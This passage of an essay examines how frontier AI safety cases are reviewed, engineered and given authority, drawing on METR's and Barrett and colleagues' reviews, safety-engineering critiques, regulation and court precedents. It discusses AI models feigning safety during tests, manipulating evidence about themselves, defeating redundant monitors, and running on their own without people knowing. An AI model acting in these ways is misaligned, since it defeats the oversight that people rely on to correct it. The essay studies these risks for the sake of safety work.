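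Barrett and colleagues also examined the backing DeepMind offered. DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples, only a short passage asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. They considered this an intuitive analogy. DeepMind also cited two works as evidence of expert consensus that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, but the reviewers thought these supported only the weaker view that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

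The reviewers also found more basic problems. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so they had to define it themselves. They could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or also its tools and memory. The case was for "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it purely as research. The case also did not state what would make it invalid, even though developers want their models to have some of the abilities that would undermine it.

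### What each kind of access allowed

| Review | What the reviewers had | What they could establish | What remained hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the February report | Survey questions, a private supplement and answers from staff | Flaws in the survey and in the rules that connected it to risk | The full follow-up conversations, which METR saw only in summary |
| METR on acceleration | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | An estimate of the pace and a judgement about its cause | From METR, some systems and models; from the public, most of the best evidence |
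| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | Published documents and brief contact | Counterexamples, weak backing and undefined terms | Any unpublished hazard analysis, and how DeepMind used the case |

Private access matters most for checking data. METR needed it to discover that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A thoughtful outsider can often challenge a warrant without private access if the company has stated it, as Barrett and colleagues did when they thought of the CrowdStrike accident. Any reader can also check the objections in their public review.

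Reviewers can see a company's internal report and still review it only lightly. In October 2026, METR staff reviewed the internal version of a different section of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on that document. The acceleration assessment went much further because METR could gather evidence beyond what Anthropic chose to include in its report.

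### Existing standards or new ones

The reviewers borrowed many of their standards. METR applied to AI what survey researchers know about how leading questions and crude answer options distort results. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 and the car industry's method of judging how critical a system is from the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it and how well they can control it. These standards have backing from other fields, and they were enough to expose real mistakes.

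Neither group could borrow a rule for how much evidence is needed to show that a frontier model's risk is low enough. METR's three tests don't supply one, and their results depend on what the reviewer already knows. METR wrote that without evidence from outside the report, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. So a reviewer who had not run separate tests on the model could grade the same flaw differently. METR's approach is sensible for judging whether a claim is true, but its grades reflect more than the company's argument.

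So far, METR is mainly creating a procedure. It published a *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* in October 2025. In March 2026, it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and included an appendix on how it had done the work. The May review followed a similar pattern and graded claims individually. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review but did not. METR said that in future it wanted companies to control only redactions. In the November documents, METR describes a right to redact and its own right to disclose that redactions were made.

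Some of the objections may become standards too. In May METR objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. The policy threshold that took effect in July concerns acceleration, which Anthropic's February argument had left out, though the timing doesn't show that the review caused the change. METR asked for backing for the early-proxy rule but did not try to provide it, so the rule is no more settled than before.

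A later reviewer may also find it harder to do what METR did in May, when it used its own test results to make up for weak evidence in the report. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automated AI research are also getting harder to measure.

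## Should the standards of safety engineering govern frontier AI?

The people who reviewed Anthropic's and DeepMind's arguments borrowed many of their standards from older fields. Some safety engineers think AI developers should borrow much more. They have worked for decades on how to argue that aircraft, reactors and medical devices are safe enough, and they see AI researchers using their vocabulary without most of their methods. AI researchers have reasons to think some of those methods don't suit a frontier model. In Toulmin's terms, the two groups disagree about which field a claim like "this model is safe to release" belongs to, and therefore about whose warrants a reviewer should apply.

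### What AI researchers borrowed and what they left out

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York make the engineers' case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They criticise what they call "alignment safety cases", the approach that AI companies, AISI and independent researchers have developed since 2024. They list 13 papers and company policies as examples. All 13 draw on safety engineering in some way, and none of the research had been formally peer reviewed.

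Feakins and colleagues complain mainly about the timing of AI safety cases. In established industries, a team starts the safety case when it starts to develop the system, and keeps it up to date until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test bird strikes on propellers, but these tests are a small part of a much longer safety argument.

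According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers leave out or neglect several practices:

- **Hazard analysis from the start.** A hazard is a potential source of harm. Engineers try to eliminate each hazard they find, and if they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe. They record whatever risk remains, and a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it.
- **Derived safety requirements.** Engineers take the general obligations in laws and industry standards and work out what these demand of their particular system.
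- **Upkeep.** Engineers keep a log of hazards and revise the safety case as they learn how the system behaves in service.

Their example is a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The model learned about these weapons from its training text, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including a side effect of training on human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

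A reviewer could use a record like this to learn what release tests can't show, such as whether anyone considered filtering the training text. But the example leaves out how much each measure reduces the risk and how much risk the owner may accept, so a developer could follow the whole procedure and still release a dangerous model.

Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. This criticism is fair because the missing argument should have stated the warrant.

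Feakins and colleagues are less fair to *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025). They read it as implying that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They reasonably suggest that these matter more for powerful systems, since people who can't see inside such a system have to rely more on whoever runs it. But they also object to a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because they think it splits up what reviewers should judge as a whole. That proposal at least shows that some AI researchers want developers to argue for safety before a model is finished.

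### Does the justification lapse?

AI researchers often introduce safety cases by pointing out that other safety-critical industries use them. Feakins and colleagues set out the reasoning as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer techniques that developers can transfer to frontier AI.
3. Therefore developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

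They then add a condition. If AI researchers transfer none of the relevant techniques, the second statement becomes irrelevant and the justification lapses.

This condition is hard to deny, but AI researchers have not met it, because they have transferred some techniques from safety engineering. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and work out the consequences. Clymer and colleagues also want outside auditors to keep checking a safety case after release, and regulators to withdraw approval if it no longer holds. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to sketch the argument during development, use the sketch to choose safeguards, and update the case when, for example, someone finds a new jailbreak. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but think it is too brief.

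A stronger version of their argument is that a record of success supports only the practice that produced it. A trial showing that ten days of an antibiotic cure an infection doesn't show that two days will. In the same way, a team that writes a safety case just before release can't cite the experience of teams that analysed hazards for years as evidence for its own. I find this version convincing, and it undermines any claim that an AI safety case deserves trust because safety cases have worked elsewhere.

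Buhl and colleagues also argue for safety cases on the grounds that stating an argument explicitly exposes its assumptions and helps reviewers find mistakes. Outsiders could produce counterexamples to DeepMind's safety case, for example, because the company had stated its premises. This benefit doesn't depend on what happened in the nuclear industry, but a reviewer who finds no mistakes still needs a reason to conclude that the model is safe.

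Deriving safety requirements from standards also poses a practical problem. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards, and call this one of the most significant challenges. A developer that wanted to follow this part of engineering practice would therefore have to invent the standards first.

### What the engineering methods assume

Engineers normally decide what a system should do before they build it. The developer of a frontier model chooses the data and training method, then has to test the model to find out what it can do. Its abilities can also change after release. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that couldn't help develop a biological weapon until it had learned from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

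Buhl and colleagues say that many established risk assessment methods are hard to apply to systems as opaque and general-purpose as frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues concede much of this. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on AI, including formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. Hazard analysis requires less knowledge of the system, so a developer that can't predict which skills a model will develop can still decide before training which dangerous material to leave out.

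Bloomfield and Rushby locate the difficulties more exactly by dividing the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, set safety requirements, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. These are difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know where people will use it. In the next two, engineers specify how the system will work and verify that the finished system meets its safety requirements. These are difficult for anything built by machine learning because nobody understands in detail how the trained system works. The last step is the assurance case, which depends on all the others.

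They report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, even though engineers mostly verify software by reviewing, analysing and testing code. They trace the accidents to flawed requirements, as with the 737 MAX. This makes it harder to apply aviation's methods to AI. Verification has the best record in aviation, but it is among the hardest steps to carry out on a trained model. Developers could attempt the earlier steps by analysing some representative uses, but those are the steps where aircraft engineers make their worst mistakes.

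Engineers also assume that a system doesn't behave well just because someone is testing it. Clymer and colleagues explain why this matters for redundancy, the usual protection against rare failures. A car with a separate brake on each wheel can still stop if one cable snaps. Similarly, a developer can use two other models to monitor an AI agent, so that all three have to fail before anything terrible happens. If the failures are independent, a developer that releases the system gradually should see individual failures become more common before they coincide.

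Models that only pretend to be safe could all misbehave at the first good opportunity, with no earlier rise in failures to warn anyone. Reactor engineers know about common-cause failures, but a pump's faults don't depend on whether it is being inspected. Engineers must also plan for intelligent attackers, but they don't have to assume that the reactor itself might be one. Recent evidence that frontier models can often distinguish tests from real use makes the possibility of deception a serious objection to relying on engineering tests alone. Buhl and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety cases might increasingly need evidence from inside the model or from its training.

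The worst potential harms from AI have also never occurred. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, call the risks "novel, fast-changing, and hard to pin down". *Safety cases explained*, an introduction for a general audience, similarly says that rare failures are especially hard to anticipate without evidence from similar systems. Reactor engineers had no record of core melts either, but they could combine the failure rates of valves and pumps to estimate the risk. A frontier model has no separate parts with failure rates of that kind.

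Extreme harms are also hard to assess the way engineers assess risk, by probability and severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the loss of all human control counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. They suggest using the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

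This doesn't solve the problem, because if the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost is disproportionate to that. The developer would have to treat the loss as finite or set a fixed limit on its probability. Other industries often set a limit above which a risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it, as Buhl and colleagues note. But applying such a limit to a frontier model requires an estimate of the probability, and there is no reliable way to make one yet.

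### Can the two approaches work together?

Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to meet engineering standards, but they don't expect anyone to verify the model itself. They point out that AI assurance lacks theories, and they argue that critical systems need different methods from everyday ones, because more effort with the same methods can't make an everyday system safe enough for critical use.

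Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting a simpler component, called a guard, around the model. The guard checks what the model does and intervenes if necessary, and engineers can verify the guard even if they can't verify the model. Reactor engineers similarly protect a core using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without modelling everything inside it. AI companies' safety frameworks rely instead on further adjustments to the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

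Guards work well when a simple measurement, such as the speed of a robot arm, shows where danger begins, but no such measurement shows whether an answer about biology would help a terrorist. A guard that could judge this might have to be another AI model, which someone would also have to verify.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious combination in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Habli also co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits from the AI system and who bears the risks. Below it is an argument about the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it. Arguments about individual AI models support this second argument. For models with a specific purpose, Habli and colleagues use methods they developed from established engineering practice.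 For general-purpose models, they adapt Clymer and colleagues' four kinds of argument.

One of their examples shows what hazard analysis can contribute during training. Researchers had built a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They identified sudden changes in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure as a hazard. The model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers changed what the model could take into account and retrained it with a penalty for large dose changes, the rate fell to 8%.

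This is the kind of early intervention that Feakins and colleagues want, and it clearly helped. But the researchers knew the hazard, could define it with a single number, and had clinicians' decisions for comparison. A frontier developer trying to find out whether a model would undermine human oversight has none of these advantages.

Habli and colleagues don't claim to have solved that problem. Safety engineers usually insist that a component is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, but Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during testing, are worrying in any context. They therefore want developers to show "with high confidence" that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and to assess the safety risk once it is clear where people will use the model.

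This division of work is sensible because the model's developer can argue about its general capabilities, and a hospital or airline can argue about its use there. But the engineering standards provide no method for reaching high confidence about hidden behaviour, so that part of the argument still lacks an accepted warrant. And if anyone can use a model for almost anything, its context may never become clear. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications instead of for general release. Engineering standards would apply much better to those cases, but developers would lose some of their current freedom to release models.

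### Do safety cases work where engineers already use them?

Feakins and colleagues treat the experience of other industries as worth inheriting. In *The BIG Argument*, however, Habli and colleagues report that critics complain of a lack of robust evidence for safety cases, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. The backing that AI researchers supposedly lose by dropping engineering practices was therefore weaker than it looked.

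The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Clymer and colleagues report her objection that safety arguments often omit important considerations or ways a system could cause harm, and that reviewers may not notice. She also warned about confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about frontier AI. The post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his view that writing a safety case would put researchers in the frame of "trying to argue why a model is safe".

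The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The failure shows that a safety case can satisfy everyone involved and still miss a fatal hazard, though it doesn't discredit the whole method.

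Habli and colleagues reply that a safety case is valuable mainly for the way of thinking behind it. They agree that without this it can become a bureaucratic exercise, as it did with the Nimrod. This defence is partly right but risky. If people blame every accident on the authors' mindset, no accident can count against safety cases. Defenders need to say how a reviewer could recognise the right mindset before an accident happens.

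Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on how the system might fail. Clymer and colleagues would use both. Outside experts would put as much effort into a case against releasing the model as the developer puts into the case for it, and a regulator would hear both sides as if in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, but they don't give the reasons, and without them the rejection is weak evidence. Paying someone to argue the other side directly addresses confirmation bias, and Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases.

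Research on whether safety cases reduce accidents doesn't settle the dispute. Buhl and colleagues rely on a 2017 study by David Rinehart and others to show that practitioners view safety cases favourably. This opinion is some evidence, since practitioners can tell when writing a safety case led them to notice a hazard. But they can't see how many accidents would have happened without it, and some write safety cases for a living, which may bias their opinion.

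Counting accidents would be more convincing but is hardly feasible. Suppose an industry has one major accident every ten years, and safety cases would halve that rate. Researchers would need roughly 500 years of records from before the change and another 500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after disasters, as British offshore oil companies did after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators often make other changes at the same time, and the years after an exceptional disaster would probably have been safer anyway.

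Nobody can show how much safety cases reduce accidents, so engineers can't demand that AI developers accept their standards as a proven way to achieve safety. They have a better argument for requiring three practices: looking for hazards before training, recording who accepted which risk, and updating the case after release. These are a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent, and the sepsis example shows that they can catch real problems. A regulator could require all three without treating compliance as proof that a model is safe.

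Researchers could also test part of Leveson's criticism without waiting for accidents. They could give one group of reviewers a safety case for a system with known faults, give another group the same evidence without the argument, and count how many faults each group finds.

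## Who can make a warrant for AI safety accepted?

Even if an experiment showed that one way of arguing for safety worked better, people would still have to adopt it. In older industries, regulators, manufacturers and standards committees took years to agree on rules for judging safety arguments. Several groups could do the same for frontier AI, and some are already trying. But people can accept an unreliable rule, so we also need to ask why they would accept a particular group's rule and whether those reasons are good.

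### Companies

AI companies wrote the first rules because they were the first to need them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. One company's view of what counts as enough evidence can therefore influence what the law requires.

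Anthropic's requirements have become less specific over time. Its early policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 it replaced these with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough for anyone to determine how large the margin should be. Since February 2026 the main standard has been a "strong argument".

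Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies this standard to several dangers. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing it won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If AI has largely automated AI research, AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so the developer should also consider whether those systems have manipulated it.

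The policy lists what a strong argument would probably include, but doesn't define "strong". In Toulmin's terms, the early policy stipulated a warrant, roughly that a model can be treated as below the threshold if it does badly enough on these tests. Version 3 leaves the developer to find its own warrant. This is reasonable when nobody can back a specific rule, but it makes it harder to show that a company has broken its policy.

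Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its own assessments are adequate. The standard of making a strong argument is mainly a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic commits to following only in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

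Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will in effect be "grading its own homework". They also say the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt costly safeguards or pause. Dropping the implied promise to pause weakened that incentive, but also made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

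The temptation is greatest when the evidence leaves room for judgement. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

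SaferAI's ratings suggest that agreement between companies on a rule would be weak evidence for it, because even if all the companies adopted the best existing practices, they would fall well short of SaferAI's standard. SaferAI also found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the whole industry. The ratings came out before version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and they measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

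### Outside evaluators

An evaluator can claim some authority if it has the expertise to find mistakes, enough access to see them and no reason to hide them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools.

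Under this arrangement Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed began in August, before the company announced the arrangement, and METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that report. So it's too early to say how much more the public will learn under the new terms.

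Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The first condition now appears to be met, since Anthropic announced in November that it had reached its threshold for automated AI research. The second depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders or of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board. The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

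Anthropic also helps to set the questions its reviewers ask. The three tests METR applied to the company's February report closely match the headings that Anthropic's policy sets for reviewers. The tests are sensible, and METR used them to raise serious objections, but an evaluator with more authority would choose its own tests.

Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no money for the assessment of research speed, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The consulting company Accenture will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for their work but says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest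 in customers trusting the models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have family, romantic or household ties to its employees, but not reviewers who are friends with them.

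METR's published findings are some evidence against the worry that it is too close to the companies it evaluates, since an evaluator that only wanted to please them would be unlikely to publish such findings. METR said in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by July. Earlier in the year, METR had used access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

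Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks, but the law gives those inspectors their access. An AI company can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, and publication rights help only while the evaluator still has access.

The evaluators' own work also has no accepted standard. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet established what information these evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. If they publish only a verdict, a company could look for an evaluator that tends to give favourable ones.

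In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators too. Cotra also thinks it's premature to talk about "verifying" safety claims, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify. On this view, evaluators should investigate the risks directly, and their evidence could become backing for a future standard. This is the most useful role for evaluators now, because their evidence would be valuable even to people who didn't trust their conclusions.

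### Researchers

Scientific communities usually come to accept a rule of inference by testing it, publishing the results and letting others attack it. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposed a code of eight principles that would build these habits into AI safety. For example, researchers would match the strength of each claim to quantified evidence, keep a register of what they don't know, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim.

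Navaie supports the proposal with a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With no positive cases in n papers, the method Navaie uses puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at

z²/(n + z²) = 1.96²/(10 + 1.96²) ≈ 27.8%

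Navaie infers that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. But Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and the interval doesn't account for coding errors or an unrepresentative sample. The measure also misses replications that come out after the original paper, as they usually do, because the original can't cite them. To find out how often researchers check one another's work, Navaie would also need to look at later papers.

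In a separate audit of eight papers, raters applied Navaie's scoring system with an agreement of 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people can use the code fairly consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more often right. Navaie says the code is meant to make claims easier to audit, not to certify that any system is safe.

A code written by one researcher has no authority until conferences, funders or laboratories adopt it. Vishwarupe and colleagues think the machine-learning conference NeurIPS could provide some of that authority. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and several other major conferences later adopted it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require reproducible evidence when a paper claims that a frontier model is safe enough, below a dangerous threshold or fit for release.

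Their proposal has three levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** Researchers release the test questions, code and scoring rules, so that anyone can rerun the evaluation. The claim gets full scientific standing.
- **Controlled.** If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** If even a confidential panel can't see the material, the claim can appear as background, but it can't justify a release or show that a model is below a threshold.

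The third level is the most original part of the proposal because it discourages secrecy. A developer could keep its evidence secret, but then nobody would have to treat its conclusion as established.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS start with a list of each paper's safety claims and their scope, then try the confidential panel a year later on at most five papers at a time. They recognise that some of the few qualified reviewers have ties to the companies they would review. They would restrict the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and exclude anyone who had worked with the submitting team in the past five years. These rules should help, but they would shrink an already small pool of reviewers.

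Reproducing a result also doesn't show that it has been interpreted correctly. If a hacking test leaves out the skill an attacker needs, another laboratory will get the same score and can draw the same wrong conclusion. Conference rules could make the data trustworthy without making the warrant any more certain. Companies can avoid the rules by publishing their safety claims elsewhere, as they mostly do now.

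Scientific acceptance also requires some agreement among specialists about what good work looks like. Baig, Joren and Benton measured something close to this in "TASTE" (August 2026), using 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which experts had chosen the better one. They estimated that humans would match the experts' choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on that figure is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

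The human figure is moderately encouraging. If two judges each picked the better proposal 87% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²). But less accurate judges who share the same mistaken assumptions could agree just as often. Comparing two proposals is also easier in one respect than judging a safety case, because the judge doesn't have to say whether either one is good enough. If experts often disagree about which research is better, a company may be able to find respected experts who will support its argument.

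### Governments and standards bodies

Governments could impose a rule that researchers still dispute, but so far they have mostly made developers explain their own reasoning and largely left open how much evidence is enough.

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A report that justifies accepting a model's risks and names foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail | Each company sets and defends its own criteria for acceptable risk |
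| California's SB 53 (2025) | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | There is no required test or maximum level of risk |
| US federal framework (2026) | Voluntary access for the government up to 30 days before release | The public can't see what evidence would satisfy the government |

The EU Code comes closest to describing a good argument. It requires developers to state what Toulmin would call the rebuttals as well as the claim. Evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal validity (they measure what they are supposed to) and external validity (the results apply outside the test). Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

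These requirements are good, but they describe the properties of adequate evidence without specifying which tests have them. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations using "standardised protocols" that reflect the "state of the art". The Code defines best practice as what providers of the most capable models accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. This should stop companies from simply pointing to what their competitors do, but someone still has to identify the better practice.

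European harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could eventually provide a warrant for AI safety. A company that follows one is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers, so a standard would settle a warrant in law very quickly. The standards bodies have so far concentrated on AI systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment, which the Act treats separately from frontier models. A standard for frontier models would need backing that researchers don't yet have. If the standards bodies simply adopted the tests companies already use, the presumption would protect companies whether or not those tests worked.

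Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SaferAI notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give written promises some force, but they also give companies a reason to promise little, because vague commitments are harder to break.

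In the United States, federal agencies have shown they can stop a release without publishing a standard of evidence. A June 2026 executive order called for the voluntary testing framework and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

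Secret criteria can't become a settled warrant in Toulmin's sense, because other people can't apply them or ask for their backing. Companies can only learn from experience what the government will allow. Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't settle what those reviewers should conclude from the evidence.

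### Courts

Laws that refer to industry consensus raise an old worry that members of a field may certify themselves. American courts have faced this problem for a century. Judges regularly hear from experts whose methods they can't fully assess, and from companies that did only what everyone else in their industry did.

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man accused of murder wanted to call an expert who had tested his truthfulness by measuring his blood pressure. The court refused to hear the expert because the method, an early lie detector, hadn't gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". This standard is close to Toulmin's idea of a settled warrant, and its result depends on how the judge defines the field. The court looked to physiologists and psychologists, but people who gave such tests for a living might have accepted the method.

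An AI company could face the same question if its expert testified that a model was safe because it had failed tests of dangerous skills. The people who design such tests might accept this inference, while safety engineers or statisticians might not. Under *Frye*, the choice between these groups could decide whether the jury heard the argument.

The Supreme Court replaced this rule for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with birth defects and their parents had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of earlier human studies. The lower courts excluded this evidence because the methods weren't generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that judges should instead ask whether a method is reliable, and suggested some things to consider:

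- whether anyone can test the method, and has
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for applying it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

General acceptance became one piece of evidence among several. The change resembles Godden's proposal to judge warrants by their reliability. An AI developer could meet several of these conditions for a test of common jailbreaks, because it can count how often the test misses them. Giving an error rate for a rule about mass casualties would be much harder.

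The *Daubert* list left a loophole for unreliable disciplines, whose practitioners might review each other's work, write standards for it and all accept it. The Supreme Court closed it in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which extended the reliability requirement to engineers and other technical experts. The Court said that general acceptance doesn't help "where the discipline itself lacks reliability", and gave astrology as an example. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator couldn't meet the requirement just by showing that other AI evaluators agree.

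The facts of *Kumho Tire* are also relevant to safety claims. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert looked for four signs that the driver had misused the tyre, for example by driving on it when it was underinflated. If he found fewer than two, and no other obvious cause, he concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre was old, had bald patches and showed some of the signs, though he thought them too slight to count.

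In *Kumho Tire*, the Court asked whether the expert's method could reliably show what had happened to the particular tyre, not whether an expert can ever learn anything by inspecting one. It agreed with the trial judge that the expert hadn't shown that the method could do this. An inability argument has a similar form, because the developer also infers its conclusion from signs it looked for and didn't find. Under the same standard, the developer would need to show that the inference is reliable for the model in question, even if it had worked for earlier models.

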